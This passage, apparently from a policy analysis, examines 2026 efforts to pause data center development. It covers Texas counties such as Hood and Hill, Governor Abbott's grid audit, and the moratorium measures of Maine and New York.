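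A Franklin County commissioner had also pointed to a health law that lets a commissioners court "enforce any law" reasonably needed to protect public health. The office reasoned that to "enforce" a law means to make people obey one that already exists, and that the Legislature says so when it also wants counties to make rules. The road statute, for example, lets counties "make and enforce" rules. A moratorium that did not enforce an existing health law would therefore probably be invalid.

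This reasoning applies to data centers as well as solar farms because it does not depend on the technology. A county that tried to pause data centers under its road or health powers would face the same objections.

But the office limited its answer to those statutes. It wrote that it did "not consider a county's authority to impose a moratorium under its other regulatory powers." Mondaq's legal commentary *Texas AG Provides Guidance on Local Efforts to Curb Solar Development* likewise noted that the opinion did not rule out solar moratoriums in general. The office did not examine Hood County's law, although it mentioned in a footnote that the chapter containing that law gives some counties zoning authority.

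The same footnote slightly supports Hood County's position. The office wrote that a moratorium is typically a temporary suspension of an existing licensing, permitting or approval process, and that Franklin County had not specified which process it wanted to suspend. Hood County had run a development permit system since 2000, and its order identified the applications staff would stop accepting.

### Hood County's special law

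Hood County's claim rests on Chapter 231, Subchapter K of the Texas Local Government Code, which the Legislature enacted in 1999. The Legislature gave its reasons in *Tex. Local Gov't Code Section 231.221*, finding that all of Hood County drains into Lake Granbury and the Brazos River, that people from across Texas visit the area for recreation, and that development without "adequate development regulations" would endanger that use. The law applies only to unincorporated land, so it could not apply to a proposed data center on land the city of Granbury had annexed.

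The main grant of power, in the Texas Legislature's *Section 231.223. Development Regulations Generally* (2019), provides that the commissioners court "may regulate" a list of subjects. They include:

- the percentage of a lot that an owner may occupy or develop
- population density and the size of buildings
- the location, design and construction of roads
- water, wastewater and drainage facilities

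In its draft order, the county also listed parks and the prevention of harm from inadequate water or wastewater facilities.

State representative Shelby Slawson, a Republican who represents Hood County, used this law to answer Bettencourt and Patterson in her own letter to Paxton on February 10. She called her colleagues "technically correct" that counties have only delegated powers, but argued that they had overlooked a law that "expressly" gave Hood County regulatory authority. She also called the attorney general opinion they cited "inapplicable," according to Texas Scorecard.

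Slawson was right that AC-0003 did not answer the question. But even if Hood County has special powers, they may not include the power to impose a moratorium, and her published comments were more cautious than Cook's. She asked Paxton for an opinion and hoped the Legislature would give the county "narrowly-tailored tools" in 2027, while Cook said the county could act. He was also running in the March Republican primary for a Senate district that included Hood County, so he had a political reason to side with its residents.

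### Does a power to regulate include a power to pause?

Supporters of the pause could argue that counties need time to write good regulations. Developers who apply before the new rules are finished can lock in the old ones, so the new rules may not cover the projects that prompted them. On this view, the power to regulate development includes the power to hold applications briefly until the regulations are ready.

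The timing of applications in Hood County gives this argument some support. Developers submitted three data center plans in December 2025 and four more between February and April 2026. A pause starting on February 10 would have kept out at least some of the later plans until the county revised its rules.

An implied power must be necessary, though, and the county soon changed its rules without a moratorium. In March, according to The Texas Tribune, the commissioners unanimously required large industrial projects to disclose more about their water, energy and drainage. They also limited structures and parking lots to 10 percent of a property, down from 50 percent, which would lower the maximum on a 2,100-acre site from 1,050 acres to 210. Subchapter K expressly grants the power to set this limit, which could restrict a project far more than a six-month delay.

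In April, Hughes wrote to the county that it had no authority even to require concept plans. That argument looks weaker than the case against a moratorium. The county can hardly enforce a limit on lot coverage or building size without seeing a plan, so a power to review plans follows from the powers on the list. But it doesn't need to stop accepting plans for six months to enforce those limits.

The wording of neighboring laws also counts against the county. The Texas Legislature lets counties around Lake Alan Henry and several other lakes regulate the "location and use of buildings, other structures, and land" for industrial and other purposes. It gave El Paso County the same power in a historic area. Hood County claimed no such power over land use when it restated its authority in the draft order. In the Texas Legislature's *Subtitle B. County Regulatory Authority*, most of the neighboring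 laws also have "Zoning" in their titles, while Subchapter K has "Development Regulations."

This difference matters because the order singled out projects by use. It would have stopped a data center or a warehouse but allowed a non-industrial building of the same size. Regulating the size of buildings and the pipes that serve them is quite different from deciding which industries may apply for a permit. Still, Hood County might have argued that it already regulated use to some extent, because its existing rules referred to "land use districts."

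Even with zoning power, Texas counties might not have been able to pause data centers. Virginia's supreme court found that Fairfax County, which had zoning authority, had no implied power to freeze applications. That decision does not bind Texas courts, but it shows that judges can accept a county's power to regulate land and still reject a moratorium.

The order's breadth was another problem. The Legislature granted the powers in Subchapter K to protect public welfare, recreation and the state's rivers and lakes. A pause on projects that threatened to use or pollute large amounts of water would have fit that purpose fairly well. But Hood County's order covered all large industrial projects, including warehouses that might use very little water. The draft listed ten possible findings for the commissioners to check off, several about groundwater, flooding and wastewater, but these could not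 have made every kind of industrial project a threat to the watershed.

A court would therefore probably have ruled against the six-month pause, though that outcome was less certain than Bettencourt suggested. A shorter pause would have had a better chance if it covered only projects with heavy water use and was tied to a specific rule in progress. To uphold it, a judge would still have had to infer a power that the Legislature had not stated.

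### The requests to the attorney general

Mills asked Paxton whether Subchapter K allowed Hood County to impose a moratorium and, if so, for how long. Texas Scorecard dates his letter to February 23, the day before the commissioners agreed to make the request. Delta County, in northeast Texas, submitted a similar request. The Texas Register's *Requests for Opinions* (2026) lists them as follows:

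| Request | From | Subject | Briefs due |
|---|---|---|---|
| RQ-0633-KP | Hood County Attorney Matthew Mills | Whether Hood County may declare a moratorium on industrial development | March 26, 2026 |
| RQ-0634-KP | Delta County Attorney Edgar Garrett Jr. | County authority to impose moratoriums on certain energy and data facilities | March 25, 2026 |

In a broader request, Delta County asked seven questions about whether counties had any "express, direct and specifically granted" authority to pause solar, wind, battery storage or data center projects, according to the Texas Association of Counties' *AG Opinions and Requests* (2026). The questions covered temporary, conditional and indefinite moratoriums.

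Paxton could have answered no to Delta County and yes to Hood County without contradicting himself, because the Hood County answer would depend on Subchapter K rather than on the general powers of Texas counties, which were the issue for Delta County. For the same reason, Lee (2026) pointed out in *North Texas county explores data center moratorium* that a favorable opinion for Hood County might not have helped counties elsewhere.

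No answer to either request had appeared in the available public records by early August. The Texas Tribune described Hood County's request on June 2 but reported no reply. The Texas Association of Counties' *AG Opinions and Requests* (2026) for August 3 listed one new opinion, about county employees. It is unclear whether Paxton's office answered or declined either request between then and early December.

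The office can answer quickly. The Texas Register announced Hood County's request in the same issue as the answer to the request numbered just before it, which concerned election inspectors. But Franklin County waited 176 days for AC-0003. At that pace, Mills would have received an answer on August 18, eight days after a six-month pause adopted on February 10 would have ended.

### What an opinion could settle

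Judges may find a Texas attorney general opinion persuasive, but they do not have to follow it. Accordingly, in AC-0003 the office predicted what a court "would likely find" and did not declare Franklin County's proposal void.

The office also does not generally interpret local ordinances or decide disputed facts. It could have told Hood County whether Subchapter K permits moratoriums in principle, but it probably would not have decided whether data centers threatened the watershed or whether the county's order went further than necessary. A developer could have sued over those questions even after a favorable opinion.

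An opinion would still have mattered in practice. If Paxton had sided with the county, he would have found it awkward to take the legal action Bettencourt and Patterson wanted, and the commissioners could have used the opinion to answer Mills's warnings. If he had sided with the lawmakers, developers could have quoted the opinion in any lawsuit, and Massingill's worry about the cost of defending a pause would have carried more weight.

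A county could also act without waiting for an opinion. In February, Van Zandt County unanimously approved a moratorium on solar, wind and battery storage projects, despite the advice in AC-0003. Hill County adopted a data center pause in May and withdrew it in June after a lawsuit, according to *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit* (Goldenstein, 2026). Neither county had Hood County's special law, so a ruling on either moratorium might have left the meaning of Subchapter K undecided. Eagle had wanted a judge to decide that question. "This needs to get down to the courthouse," he told Massingill on February 24, shortly before losing the second vote.

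## What happened when Texas communities acted anyway?

Hill County, about 55 miles south of Fort Worth, adopted a one-year pause on data center construction on May 12, 2026. A developer sued, and the county repealed the pause after 23 days. The two sides settled before a judge ruled on whether a Texas county may adopt such a pause. The city of San Marcos banned data centers through its zoning code, which gave it a stronger legal position than Hill County's. In August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit that delayed large data centers across most of the state.

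Hill County and Hood County are easy to confuse, but only Hill County enacted a pause. Hood County's commissioners twice rejected one, and developers sued them over individual projects.

### Hill County's pause

Hill County commissioners voted 3–2 to stop construction of new data centers, power plants and large battery storage projects on unincorporated land. The Texas Tribune reported that this appeared to be the first data center moratorium by a Texas county. County Judge Shane Brassell and commissioners Jim Holcomb and Larry Crumpton voted for it.

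Residents were worried about noise, water and electricity, particularly because of a 300-acre project near Hillsboro. Brassell believed that at least eight data centers were planned, but he had learned of them by word of mouth because developers did not have to tell the county. He wanted time to study the projects' effects. Holcomb hoped state leaders would see the vote as "a plea for help" rather than defiance.

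The commissioners knew the legal risk. County Attorney David Holmes told them he did not believe they had the authority to enact a moratorium, no matter how they revised it. According to RCM Hill's *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026), which began the lawsuit, Brassell said "it's illegal" and Holcomb said "it's against the law" before both voted for the moratorium.

Paterson, the land use specialist at the University of Texas, was more optimistic. He told The Texas Tribune that Hill County was on "good grounds" because its pause had an end date and officials wanted to study risks to health and safety. But neither reason could give the county the authority it lacked, and it had no special development law like Hood County's.

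### RCM Hill's lawsuit

RCM Hill sued the county, Brassell, Holcomb and Crumpton in federal court in Waco on May 27. The company wanted to develop Project Aquila, a 1,235 MW data center on more than 800 acres near Hillsboro. It was under contract to buy the land for more than $80 million and had spent nearly $1 million on the project over 16 months.

The pause threatened the project's connection to the power grid. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates the state's main grid, was preparing a study called Batch Zero to decide how much power large new customers could receive and which lines they would need. To stay in the study, a developer had to attest that it had every discretionary approval local government required, or that it needed none. RCM Hill had relied on a letter in which Brassell confirmed that the county had no zoning and required no building permit.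 The company said it could not attest to this while the pause was in force.

RCM Hill had until July 10 to give its attestation to the utility and until July 24 to post a deposit:

1,235 MW × $50,000 per MW = $61.75 million

ERCOT was due to classify the projects on August 7. RCM Hill said missing Batch Zero would delay Project Aquila by a year or more. Projects in later batches might have to wait years for new transmission lines, according to E&E News' *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*. A county pause of a few months could therefore have caused a much longer delay.

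The company made four main claims:

- The county had no power to adopt the pause. Under Texas Supreme Court precedent, an implied county power must be indispensable to a power the state has expressly granted, not just convenient.
- The pause took the company's property without compensation, in violation of the Fifth Amendment.
- The county denied the company due process by creating a new barrier without adequate standards, notice or a meaningful chance to be heard.
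- The pause violated similar protections in the Texas Constitution, as well as its limits on retroactive laws and interference with contracts.

The first claim was the strongest, for the reasons lawyers had given when they advised Hood County against a moratorium. The taking claim was harder to prove. RCM Hill argued that the pause destroyed all economically viable use of the site, but most of the land was appraised at $7,100 an acre for farming. At that price, 800 acres would still have been worth about $5.7 million. The Supreme Court had held in *Tahoe-Sierra* that a much longer pause was not automatically a taking.

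RCM Hill had a better argument about its investment-backed expectations, since it had spent money on the project after the county said no approval was necessary. But the company estimated the county's potential liability at more than $100 million, over 100 times what it had spent. That figure depended largely on the value of a project that still needed financing, tenants and a grid connection.

The county's defense is known mainly from public statements. Brassell said the pause would give officials time to study data centers, and Holcomb said it was not meant to impair anyone's property rights. Neither statement addressed the claim that the county lacked authority, and RCM Hill could have used the county attorney's advice against the county.

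### The checklist and the settlement

On June 4 the commissioners unanimously repealed the pause and adopted a checklist for developers of major industrial projects. The checklist covers expected water use, traffic, noise and economic effects, according to KERA News' *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026). The new policy also calls for notifying nearby residents and local media when a developer proposes a major project.

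*Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (K&L Gates, 2026) describes the new process as a way to influence a project's cost and timing "without formally blocking development." The checklist gives the county information that Brassell previously had to gather by word of mouth, but it does not give commissioners a general power to refuse a data center based on that information.

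According to Goldenstein, Brassell said the checklist drew its authority from state statutes and was on firmer legal ground. K&L Gates noted that the checklist's legality was still in question. The county could probably defend a request for traffic information more easily by tying it to its power over roads. Requiring a study of economic effects, or refusing to let construction begin until the developer provided one, would be riskier.

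The repeal did not end the lawsuit. Holmes told the commissioners on June 9 that the county had hoped for a quick dismissal but RCM Hill had not indicated that it would drop the case, according to Lakelander's *Federal suit moves forward despite county reversal* (2026). The company argued that the county owed compensation from the moment it adopted the pause. A government can still owe compensation for a temporary taking after it repeals the rule that caused it, but RCM Hill would first have had to prove that the pause was a taking.

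RCM Hill later withdrew the suit, and the county agreed to pay $100,000 toward the company's attorney fees, according to KXXV's *Data center developer drops lawsuit after U-turn by Hill County*. That was about 0.1 percent of the damages it had sought. The money came from a contingency fund, and Brassell said the county would not lose any services. He said the lawsuit felt like a loss "in many ways," but it had drawn the state's attention and revealed projects the county had not known about. He had earlier told Goldenstein that some less desirable projects left the county because of the pause.

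It seems doubtful that Hill County could have avoided the lawsuit by copying Van Zandt County's February moratorium on green energy projects, although a Hillsboro resident told KXXV otherwise. Van Zandt County's moratorium had no firmer legal basis, and different wording would not have given Hill County a power it lacked.

### The lawsuits in Hood County

Two developers' lawsuits against Hood County concerned its handling of concept plans.

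Pacifico Energy sued over Fort Spunky, an 862-acre campus with a request for 100 MW from the grid. The commissioners had approved its concept plan, but they revoked the approval 3–2 after a local water utility refused to supply the site, according to The Texas Tribune. Pacifico argued that the county had no power to reject the project over water and sought at least $250,000. The county could cite its special law, which covers water facilities. The case was still pending in early June, and its later outcome is unclear.

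The second case involved Project Red and Project Yellow, two campuses that National CRE Holdings and Greenland Capital proposed on 677 acres next to existing power plants. The commissioners twice postponed votes on them, asking the developers to disclose more and follow the stricter rules the county had adopted in March. The developers argued that the county had missed a 30-day deadline under state law and that their plans were therefore automatically approved.

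The deadline applies to types of plans listed in a statute, including site plans, general plans and land development applications. The county argued that the projects' concept plans did not fit the definition. District Judge Bryan Bufkin dismissed the case with prejudice on July 14, according to KTTZ's *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers* (2026), so the developers cannot file the same claims again.

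The developers appealed to the Second Court of Appeals, according to *The Hood County Data Center Lawsuit* by Texas Policy Research, a group that favors limited government. No decision was publicly known by early December. The developers have a plausible argument, since "general plan" and "land development application" are broad terms that might cover a concept plan.

KTTZ reported that the dismissal reinforced the county's authority to review large industrial projects. Texas Policy Research read it more narrowly, as a decision about statutory interpretation and procedure. The narrower reading is more convincing because the dispute was about whether a deadline applied. If the ruling stands, Hood County can take more than 30 days to review a concept plan, which would give it some of the time that moratorium supporters wanted. The county will still need a lawful reason to reject a project.

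A longer review can still end in approval without conditions. In June, Hood County commissioners voted 3–1 to approve the Comanche Circle data center with no conditions (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *Hood County approves Comanche Circle data center without conditions after contentious meeting*).

### San Marcos and Fort Worth

The San Marcos city council voted 4–3 on June 16 to define data centers in its zoning code and exclude them from every part of the city. San Marcos was the first Texas city to ban them, according to *San Marcos ban data centers, testing its local control* (Ma, 2026). No one had proposed a data center inside the city, but developers had proposed at least two nearby on unincorporated land in Hays County, where the ban does not apply. The county's commissioners passed a resolution to pause data centers because of water scarcity, but it was not legally binding.

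San Marcos had two legal advantages over Hill County. As one of 352 home-rule cities in Texas, it did not need a specific state law allowing it to act. It also already had zoning power, which it used to exclude data centers, while Hill County had no zoning to amend. Because no project was pending in San Marcos, it was also harder for a developer to argue that the city had taken away something the developer had already been promised.

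Smaller Texas cities without home rule have less power than home-rule cities, and Houston and Alvin have no zoning laws.

Bettencourt told The Texas Tribune that he planned to challenge the San Marcos ban. He argued that it violated both the 2025 law on city moratoriums (House Bill 2559) and a 2023 law that restricts local rules that conflict with state law. San Marcos could answer that it had changed its permanent zoning rules, not suspended applications. Bettencourt could reply that an indefinite ban evades the limits on temporary ones. It is unclear whether he went ahead with the challenge.

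House Bill 2559 may make a ban easier to pass than a moratorium. The law requires a three-fourths vote for a moratorium, which is six votes on a seven-member council, while San Marcos adopted its permanent ban with four.

Several Fort Worth council members called for a temporary pause while the city rewrote its rules. Texas Policy Research reported that the city was considering distances from neighboring property, noise, cooling systems and effects on infrastructure. Fort Worth has the zoning power that counties lack, but a formal moratorium would have to meet the notice, voting and time limits in House Bill 2559. The council is not known to have adopted one. It could also regulate data centers through ordinary zoning changes without a moratorium.

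### How the state's position changed

Texas Republicans disagreed about what the state should do, but some of their apparently conflicting positions were compatible. Opposing a county's power to pause projects does not rule out state limits on data centers. The main positions before August were:

- February 7: The state Republican Party's executive committee adopted its resolution on evaporative cooling. This was a conditional objection to certain projects, not support for county moratoriums.
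- February 10: Bettencourt opposed county pauses. He later told The Texas Tribune that Texas could not allow "a crazy patchwork quilt" of local regulations, an argument that leaves room for statewide rules.
- February 24: Hood County's commissioners asked Abbott for a special session. His spokesperson did not commit to one, but said data centers had to bring their own water and disconnect if Texans lacked what they needed.
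- June 10: Abbott recommended new state regulation of the industry, according to Martinez (2026) in *Greg Abbott recommends data center industry crack down*.
- June 30: Abbott called for a ban on data centers in rural neighborhoods while campaigning for reelection.

News reports differ on the scope of Abbott's June 30 proposal. Goldenstein and Guo (2026) described it in a headline as a ban "in rural Texas," while Ardary (2026), in *Abbott wants to prohibit building of data centers in rural Texas neighborhoods*, reported a ban only in rural neighborhoods. The narrower ban might still allow a data center on a remote ranch, while the broader one would affect many more of the planned projects. Either would probably need a new state law.

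Meanwhile, legislators had been assigned to study data center development and water use before the 2027 session. At a seven-hour Senate hearing in September, the Public Utility Commission of Texas reported that only 155 of the 377 data centers it surveyed, about 41 percent, had provided water information on time. This left legislators with limited evidence on water use, one of the main complaints about the industry.

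### Abbott's August order

On August 3, Abbott directed the utility commission and ERCOT to audit every data center seeking a grid connection before any project moved forward. ERCOT had received requests for more than 474 GW of power, over five times the grid's record peak demand, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). About 90 percent of the new requests came from data centers.

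Developers had to disclose their owners, tax breaks, power and water supplies, cooling technology and plans to protect neighbors. A project that failed to meet the requirements would be denied a connection.

ERCOT told the commission on August 20 that it had paused the Batch Zero study and stopped approving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more to start service (ERCOT, 2026). The pause disrupted the August 7 classification date that RCM Hill had sued to protect. State officials could delay the whole group of large projects through the grid, although a county had lacked clear authority to delay Project Aquila.

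The commission later let ERCOT continue processing projects during the audit, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). But ERCOT said it still would not approve any large data centers to begin operating until after the November election, Inside Climate News reported in *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. ERCOT aimed to file its audit report by December 10, according to Utility Dive (2026).

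The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, did not oppose the audit outright. Its state policy director, Dan Diorio, told E&E News that the review could distinguish responsible developers from bad ones, but urged officials to move quickly. Critics said Abbott needed to call legislators back to pass laws, according to KERA News' *Texas governor's data center moratorium prompts calls for special legislative session* (2026).

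Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, wanted an emergency order imposing a moratorium until the Legislature met, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas halts power grid connections for new data centers*. Both candidates for governor in the November election therefore wanted limits. Hunt and McAfee (2026) reported on August 19 in *Austin-area residents are pushing for data center bans* that members of both parties wanted limits on water and power use, but divisions among state leaders had slowed progress.

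### Elections and bills for 2027

The elections also changed who would handle the issue in Hood County and in the Senate. Massingill, who had voted against Hood County's pause, did not seek another term as county judge. Mark Lowery, a Republican who called himself "a solid no" on data centers, ran unopposed to replace him. The February votes were 3–2, so one changed vote could produce a majority for a pause if the others stayed the same. A new majority would not give the county any new legal authority.

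David Cook, who had told Hood County it could adopt a moratorium, won election to the state Senate. In November he joined a bill by Senator Charles Perry, a Republican who chairs the committee on water, agriculture and rural affairs. The bill has 15 joint authors, all but one of them Republicans, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Senator Charles Perry Files Legislation to Protect Texas Water Resources and Communities* (2026). Perry and the joint authors, who do not include Bettencourt, make up a bare majority of the 31-member Senate.

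Perry's Senate Bill 338 would:

- require future data centers to use closed-loop cooling, another equally efficient technology, or alternative sources such as brackish water and seawater
- make developers disclose expected water needs and operators report actual use each year
- let the utility commission set statewide standards for noise, light and other effects on neighbors, possibly including buffer zones
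- limit local property tax abatements to 50 percent of a data center's market value and attach cleanup obligations

Data centers would have to comply with the water, reporting and nuisance rules to get certain state approvals, grid connections and local tax abatements. These conditions could be more effective than a small fine, because a large data center that cannot connect to the grid must find another source of power.

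The cooling rule addresses the concern in the Republican committee's February resolution. According to the utility commission, evaporative systems use about 3.8 times as much water for cooling as closed-loop systems. Like Vermont's vetoed H.727, the bill sets conditions for new data centers rather than stopping them.

The utility commission plans to ask the Legislature for more power to regulate data centers, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Some state officials have also expressed interest in giving counties more authority. Perry's proposal would give the commission power to set statewide standards, but the announcement includes no new power for counties to pause or reject a project.

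## Did any state put a pause into force?

New York became the first state to pause large data centers when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order on July 14, 2026. The order suspended most state environmental permits for sites of 50 MW or more. Texas followed in August, when Abbott halted grid approvals. No state is known to have enacted a pause through its legislature by early December. Maine's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature passed one in June but still had not sent it to Hochul six months later.

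### How many states considered a pause

As of June 8, 2026, 14 states, including Michigan and Vermont, had considered or were still considering a moratorium, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026), a policy research center in Albany, New York. Bills in 12 of the 14 states had not moved past introduction.

Earlier counts were lower. The National Conference of State Legislatures listed six states in February, and States Newsroom found at least 11 in early March. The count rose partly because of new bills and partly because trackers added older bills they had not yet listed. The Rockefeller Institute's May brief named only seven of the 14 states. Its June update presented the others as newer proposals, although Vermont's bill dated from January and Michigan's from February.

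The total also depends on what counts as a pause. Abbott's halt in Texas came two months after the list and was not a bill. Counting it would bring the total to 15 states. Wisconsin is on the list, but its bill would have barred data centers from operating until they met certain conditions, which is close to a set of siting criteria.

The proposals differed in size threshold, length and how they would end:

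- Georgia had at least two bills. One would have paused new data centers until March 2027. The other, House Bill 1059, would have stopped local governments from issuing permits until December 2028.
- Maryland's House Bill 120 would have stopped construction and permits for data centers of any size until new legislation passed. If lawmakers had failed to agree on rules, the pause would have continued, whereas Michigan's would have expired.
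- South Dakota's Senate Bill 232 would have stopped companies from building or expanding data centers of 50 MW or more until June 30, 2027. Lawmakers tabled it. The state instead protected local governments' power to ban data centers themselves.
- Virginia's House Bill 1515 had a threshold of only 1 MW. It would have lasted until utilities had met all outstanding requests for grid connections, or until July 2028.

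### Maine's bill

Maine's L.D. 307, sponsored by Democratic representative Melanie Sachs, would have barred state agencies and municipalities from approving data centers of 20 MW or more before November 1, 2027. It would also have barred them from accepting applications, according to the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*. In this respect it was stricter than Michigan's bill, which would have let a township process an application during the pause and approve it the day the pause ended.

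The bill did not directly prohibit construction or operation, so a developer with every necessary approval could have continued. It had no exemption for projects with only some of their permits.

*New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers* (Casper, 2026) called the Maine measure an 18-month moratorium, but it would probably have lasted about 15 months, because ordinary Maine laws take effect 90 days after the legislative session ends.

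L.D. 307 would also have created a council of state officials, utilities and other groups to study electricity costs, grid reliability, water use and effects on host communities. The council's report would have been due on February 1, 2027, nine months before the end of the pause, and a legislative committee could then have introduced a bill based on it. This schedule was much tighter than the one in Vermont's S.205.

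### Why Governor Mills vetoed it

Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat then running for the US Senate, vetoed the bill on April 24, objecting that it did not exempt a $550 million project in the town of Jay. In her veto letter, she called a moratorium "appropriate" given what massive data centers had done to the environment and electricity rates in other states, and wrote that she would have signed the bill with that exemption (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026).

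The developer planned to build on the site of the Androscoggin Mill, a paper mill that closed in 2023. The mill then made up an estimated 22 percent of Jay's tax base, according to the Office of the Governor of Maine's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*. Governor Mills expected the data center to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. She argued that it would avoid the harms the bill was meant to prevent because it would reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment. The town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce had all asked her to exempt the project.

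Lawmakers had a way to do so without naming Jay in the law. The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "B" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*, an alternative version of the bill, would have let developers ask the state's Public Utilities Commission for an exemption. A developer would have needed:

- control of the site before the law took effect
- a connection agreement, or written confirmation from the utility that it had enough capacity without upgrades paid for by other customers
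- the ability to finance the project and sign a construction contract promptly
- an arrangement to pay the full cost of any infrastructure the project required

The commission would also have had to find that the project would not materially raise other customers' costs or harm local water resources. The Jay project had a plausible case because it was already under contract and planned to use existing electrical infrastructure. But the commission would have had to hold a formal proceeding to decide, and the developer might still have lost. The version that reached Mills contained no such process.

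The bill had passed the House 79–62 and the Senate 21–13, according to The Maine Monitor's *Jay data center can proceed*. Neither margin was large enough to override a veto. When the House voted again on April 29, support fell to 72, with 65 against, as the Maine House of Representatives' *Roll Call No. 828V* (2026) shows:

137 members voting × 2/3 = 91.3, so 92 votes needed

92 − 72 = 20 votes short

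Nearly all Democratic legislators had supported the bill when it first passed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). To override the veto, supporters therefore needed far more votes from outside the party than they had.

### What Maine did instead

Maine did not enact the pause, but it still set up a study. On the day of the override vote, Mills signed an executive order creating a 15-member advisory council similar to the one in the bill, News From The States reported. The order also told the state energy department to find ways to protect electricity customers from data centers' costs, according to the Office of the Governor of Maine's *Governor Mills Signs Executive Order to Establish Maine Data Center Advisory Council*. When she vetoed L.D. 307, Mills had also signed L.D. 713, which excludes data centers from the state's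 business development tax incentives.

The Jay project did not go ahead quickly. *Developer revives data center plan for old Maine paper mill* (Valigra, 2026) reports that the mill's owner filed new permit applications in November to restart it. If L.D. 307 had become law, state agencies would have had to refuse those applications for another year. *Hannah Pingree says Jay shouldn’t be data center ‘testing ground’* (Valigra, 2026) reports that the governor-elect made that remark the next day. The pause went unsigned because of the Jay project, which will therefore face a more skeptical governor in 2027.

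The council released draft recommendations on environmental, energy and economic issues in early December and invited public comment (Budion, 2026, *In draft report, advisory council says Maine needs thorough protections*). The recommendations would remove several incentives that developers often seek (Shepherd, 2026, *What Maine's proposed data center rules would do*).

### New York's bill

New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4, in the last hours of its 2026 session. The Senate voted 44–16 and the Assembly 102–39, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Lawmakers had considered a three-year pause but settled on one year.

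The New York State Assembly's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) would bar the state's Department of Environmental Conservation from issuing any permit or other approval to a data center with a peak demand of 20 MW or more for a year after the act takes effect. It exempts renewals and changes to existing permits, as well as any data center that has started construction by the day the act takes effect. Local governments could still approve projects during that year.

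The department would have had to publish a report on data centers' effects within 18 months. Since the pause would have lasted only 12 months, permits could have resumed six months before the report was due. Unless the department finished early, lawmakers would have had no time to turn its recommendations into law before the next projects were approved. Finishing early would have been difficult because the act required at least 120 days of public comment on a draft and hearings in at least five regions.

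The pause is a small part of the act. Its permanent rules would:

- put large data centers in their own classes for electricity, gas and water rates, so that they pay all the costs of serving them
- require data centers of 5 MW or more to get a third of their electricity from renewable sources from 2030, two-thirds from 2035 and 90 percent from 2040
- make new data centers of 20 MW or more pay for home energy upgrades and infrastructure in their host communities
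- require a public hearing at least three months before the state approves a large data center
- set wage and apprenticeship standards for construction

Assembly energy chair Didi Barrett called the bill "both timely and common sense" (French, 2026, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*). Industry representatives worried that a moratorium would make data center companies think they were unwelcome in the state.

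### Hochul's executive order

Forty days after the bill passed, Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62 without waiting for the bill to become law. She directed the environmental department to stop processing certain applications to build or expand data centers that use, or could use, at least 50 MW. The order covers discretionary permits, which require officials to exercise judgment rather than just check that an application meets fixed requirements. These can include wetland, air and water permits.

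An application goes on hold if the department had not declared it complete before July 14. The hold lasts until another agency, the Department of Public Service, finishes a statewide environmental study. The order does not limit the pause to one year, although Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) reported that it would last up to that long. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) explains that Hochul estimated about a year, but the pause will end when the study does.

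The order sets firmer dates for related work on connecting data centers to the grid. The Department of Public Service must hold a technical conference by December 31, 2026, and publish a proposal by February 12, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). It must also consider a fund for grid improvements that data centers would pay into.

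| | Bill passed June 4 | Executive order of July 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size for the pause | 20 MW | 50 MW |
| Approvals paused | All new approvals from the environmental department | Discretionary permits from the environmental department |
| Local approvals | Continue | Continue |
| Length | One year from signing | Until the state finishes its study |
| Projects under construction | Exempt | No exemption |
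| Applications already complete | Paused unless construction has begun | Exempt |
| Permanent rules | Rates, renewable energy, community benefits and labor | None, but agencies must study or propose several |

The order is narrower than the bill overall, as DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) notes, but it could stop some projects that the bill would exempt. If a 100 MW data center is under construction but its application for a required wetland permit was incomplete on July 14, the order puts that permit on hold, while the bill would let the department issue it. If the application was complete but construction had not begun, the bill would hold up the permit and the order would not.

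The difference between the 20 and 50 MW thresholds probably matters less. New York's grid operator had 48 large proposals in its queue at the end of 2025, totaling about 12 GW, or an average of 250 MW each. The Rockefeller Institute described five controversial projects of 180 to 635 MW, all well above both thresholds. Some proposals in the queue may be smaller, but most of the capacity must come from large sites.

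Neither measure stops all construction. Under the order, a project of any size can proceed if it needs only local approvals. Some very large sites may be able to avoid state permits, although this would be difficult for a developer that fills wetlands or installs many diesel generators.

### The bill in December

The bill was still pending after Hochul's order. Legislators and environmental groups were still pressing for it in late July (French, 2026, *NY Democratic lawmakers, environmental groups continue push for data center rules*). On December 2, the bill still had not reached Hochul, and supporters rallied for her to sign it (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*). New York's governor cannot sign or veto a bill until the legislature delivers it, which can take months.

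If Hochul signed the bill on December 31, 2026, its pause would run until the end of 2027, perhaps several months longer than the order's. It would also cover sites between 20 and 50 MW. The bill's permanent rules would make a bigger difference, because the order delays permits but does not set electricity rates or renewable energy requirements.

More than two-thirds of all members in each chamber voted for the bill, enough to override a veto if nobody changed sides. But the legislature's term ends at the end of the year, so a veto in late December would leave almost no time for an override vote.

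### How a 60 MW data center would fare

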